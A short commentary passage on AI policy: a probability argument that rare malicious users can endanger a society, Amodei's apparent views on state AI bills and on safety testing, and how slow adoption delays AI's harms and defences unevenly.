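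A powerful AI system can put a whole society at risk before most people benefit from it, because a single attacker may be able to harm everyone, while a cure has to reach each patient. Suppose 1% of a country's 300 million people use such a system, and one user in a million would try to use it for a serious attack. Only 1% of the population would get the benefits, but there would be about three would-be attackers on average, and a 95% chance of at least one.

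Amodei answered that most such state bills never pass and that officials do not fully enforce all of those that do. He called the Tennessee bill "dumb" and said he worried more about drug approval. He wants lighter rules for AI's health benefits and stricter ones for AI itself. At the time of the interview, the stricter rules he wanted were mainly requirements that companies be open about their safety testing. By mid-2026, he wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models and governments to be able to block the release of those that posed unacceptable risks.

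The combination makes sense, but both parts depend on the legislatures he compares to Treebeard. He hopes they will move faster than usual because the risks are now visible and the public is worried. He also fears that society will not have the time to get used to new dangers that it had with explosives and video cameras. If legislatures do not speed up, that fear will apply even if the cures are late.

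Slow adoption would delay some of AI's harms along with its benefits. AI can take jobs only as fast as employers adopt it, and a government that wants to watch its citizens with AI has to buy and install the system first. Slow adoption gives no such protection against a small group that wants to build a biological weapon or break into computers, and it also delays the defences. If a hospital takes three years to install better security software, attackers have three years to use AI against the old system.
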